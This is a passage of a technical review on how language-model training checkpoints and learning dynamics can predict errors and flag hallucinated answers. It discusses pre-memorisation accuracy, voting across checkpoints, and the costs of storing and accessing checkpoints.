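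Models can also change how they arrive at an answer. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the series, reports that after 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more accurate on questions whose terms were common in the training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how models compare two things, using 26 checkpoints from each of four models in OLMo 2, another series with public training data. One strategy it tracks is judging by how often the two names occur in text, for example when comparing the areas of two countries.

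These changes can be abrupt. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave checkpoints of the newer OLMo 3 solved sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. When it failed, it tended to continue the pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

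In this case, a disagreement score could rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Suppose training had ended at 2.21 trillion tokens. Every correct final answer would disagree with the previous checkpoint, which got everything wrong. The wrong final answers would mostly agree with it, if both checkpoints had continued the pattern. Comparing a prompt with similar prompts at the same checkpoint would at least show that the model's answers had changed across the whole task.

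### Several epochs again in fine-tuning

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on a much smaller dataset for several epochs, so they can again record a history for each example. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned models on maths problems with written solutions. By the end, many models could reproduce the training solutions almost perfectly, yet their test accuracies differed widely. What a model could do before it memorised the solutions was a better guide to its test accuracy.

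They treat a solution as memorised once its perplexity falls to a threshold p or below. At each epoch, they also sample several answers to the problem and record the share that are correct, Acc. Then

pre-memorisation accuracy at epoch m = min{ highest Acc at any epoch up to m with perplexity above p, Acc at epoch m }

Here is a made-up example with p = 1.5 and the same perplexities for two problems.

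| Epoch | Perplexity of the training solution | Accuracy on problem A | Accuracy on problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model reaches perfect accuracy on both A and B, but its pre-memorisation accuracy is 0.7 on A and 0.1 on B. It could mostly solve A in its own way before memorising it, but got B right only by copying. Dataset cartography would average over all the epochs, including those after memorisation.

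Kang and colleagues averaged this measure over the training problems and compared the average with test accuracy across runs that differed in learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. The table shows how much of the variation in test accuracy the average accounts for (R²).

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

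These numbers are inflated because p was chosen to best predict test accuracy. On GSM8K with Llama, though, a threshold set on one to three runs also worked well for the other runs. Setting p still requires some labelled test data, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent evidence.

Pre-memorisation accuracy also helps identify individual training problems that the model answers less reliably. When Kang and colleagues made the model begin its answer with "First" or "We know that", accuracy fell most on problems where this measure was low. On GSM8K, adding rephrased versions of such problems to the training set took half as much data to reach a given test accuracy as adding problems at random. But the measure requires the right answer and a written solution that the model trained on, so it can't show whether the model's answer to a new question is wrong.

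### Judging a new answer

Very little published work uses a language model's checkpoints to detect invented facts. TRAIT, which detects adversarial examples, works on fine-tuned text classifiers, which output a single class rather than generated text. The usual methods for detecting invented facts need only the finished model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes several, such as checking whether repeated answers agree, asking the model how likely its answer is to be true, and training a small predictor on its internal features.

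Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) take the closest approach in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 maths problems, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They saved eight checkpoints per run, tested them on new questions, and counted the questions that the final checkpoint got wrong but an earlier one had answered correctly. Depending on the model and test, these made up 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions in the test.

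These percentages are shares of all the problems, though the paper's abstract wrongly describes them as shares of the final errors. For Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, the figure on a set of olympiad problems was 19.0%. The final model got 60.3% of those problems wrong, so an earlier checkpoint had solved nearly a third of the problems it missed.

The highest figure, 56.1%, comes from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. The final model scored 25.3% on it, about what guessing would give. Eight independent guesses would include the right option 90% of the time, so most of this apparent forgetting may be luck.

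Checkpoints can vote on an answer even when the right one isn't known, as it must be to find a forgotten solution. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question and chose the most common one. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was about 13% when all the answers came from the final checkpoint and above 21% when they came from all eight checkpoints. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain is two or three questions, but two other competition sets also showed gains of about seven percentage points. Like a snapshot ensemble, this method uses the checkpoints to change the answer. A natural next step would be to test whether a close vote predicts an error, and whether it does so better than a close vote among answers from the final checkpoint alone.

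*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) uses disagreement between a base model and a separate reasoning model to predict errors. It averages the 100 largest token-level disagreements in an answer, and wrong answers tend to have higher averages. Two checkpoints from the same run might disagree less because they share most of their training.

*Hallucination Detox* (2024) uses variation between checkpoints during training to make a model hallucinate less. Its method finds the internal features that vary most over three checkpoints and switches them off for the next three. It doesn't judge individual answers, and it can lower general performance. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a medical dataset this way, it scored 0.42 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 0.64 after normal training.

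A detector would also need a definition of disagreement for free text. One option is to have each checkpoint score the final model's answer, as averaged early stopping does with the final model's predicted class. This is faster than generating new answers, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. But long answers give checkpoints more places to disagree, and early checkpoints assign almost any good answer a lower probability than later ones do. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to turn a sequence's probabilities into an abstention score, even for one model, and that small changes to a prompt can hide the effect under study.

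Stable errors are a problem here as well. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) takes false statements from the answers a model generates during training, turns them into multiple-choice questions and tests later checkpoints on them. If a model memorises its own false statements, as the title states, its later checkpoints will agree on them.

### Storage, access and later training stages

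At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, and 26 of them take about 1.7 terabytes. In fine-tuning, developers can avoid most of this storage by training and saving only a small set of added parameters, as in the test of TRAIT on RoBERTa. Li and colleagues found that voting across eight such checkpoints still beat sampling from the last one.

Outsiders usually can't get the checkpoints. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) calls the shortage of pretraining checkpoints a major obstacle. It uses OLMo 2 and SmolLM2, which are exceptions, though SmolLM2's checkpoints begin rather late in training. A company that sells access to a model could compute trajectories from its own checkpoints, but its customers could not check those trajectories.

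Even a complete set of checkpoints covers several different tasks. A pretraining checkpoint continues text, while the finished model follows instructions, so the two may respond differently to a question that both could answer. To address this, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) fine-tunes each pretraining checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, which adds a training run per checkpoint. Using only checkpoints from the last stage is simpler, but it leaves out what the model learned and forgot in earlier stages.

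A model can lose many correct answers between training stages. Li and colleagues compared OpenR1-7B, a model fine-tuned for reasoning, with the model it came from. Accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 42.5% to 56.6%, but the fine-tuned model also missed some problems the original had solved, amounting to 9.2% of the total. It must therefore have solved another 23.3% that the original had missed. When only one of the two models was right, it was the fine-tuned one about 72% of the time, so a detector that treated every such disagreement as a warning would mostly flag improvements.
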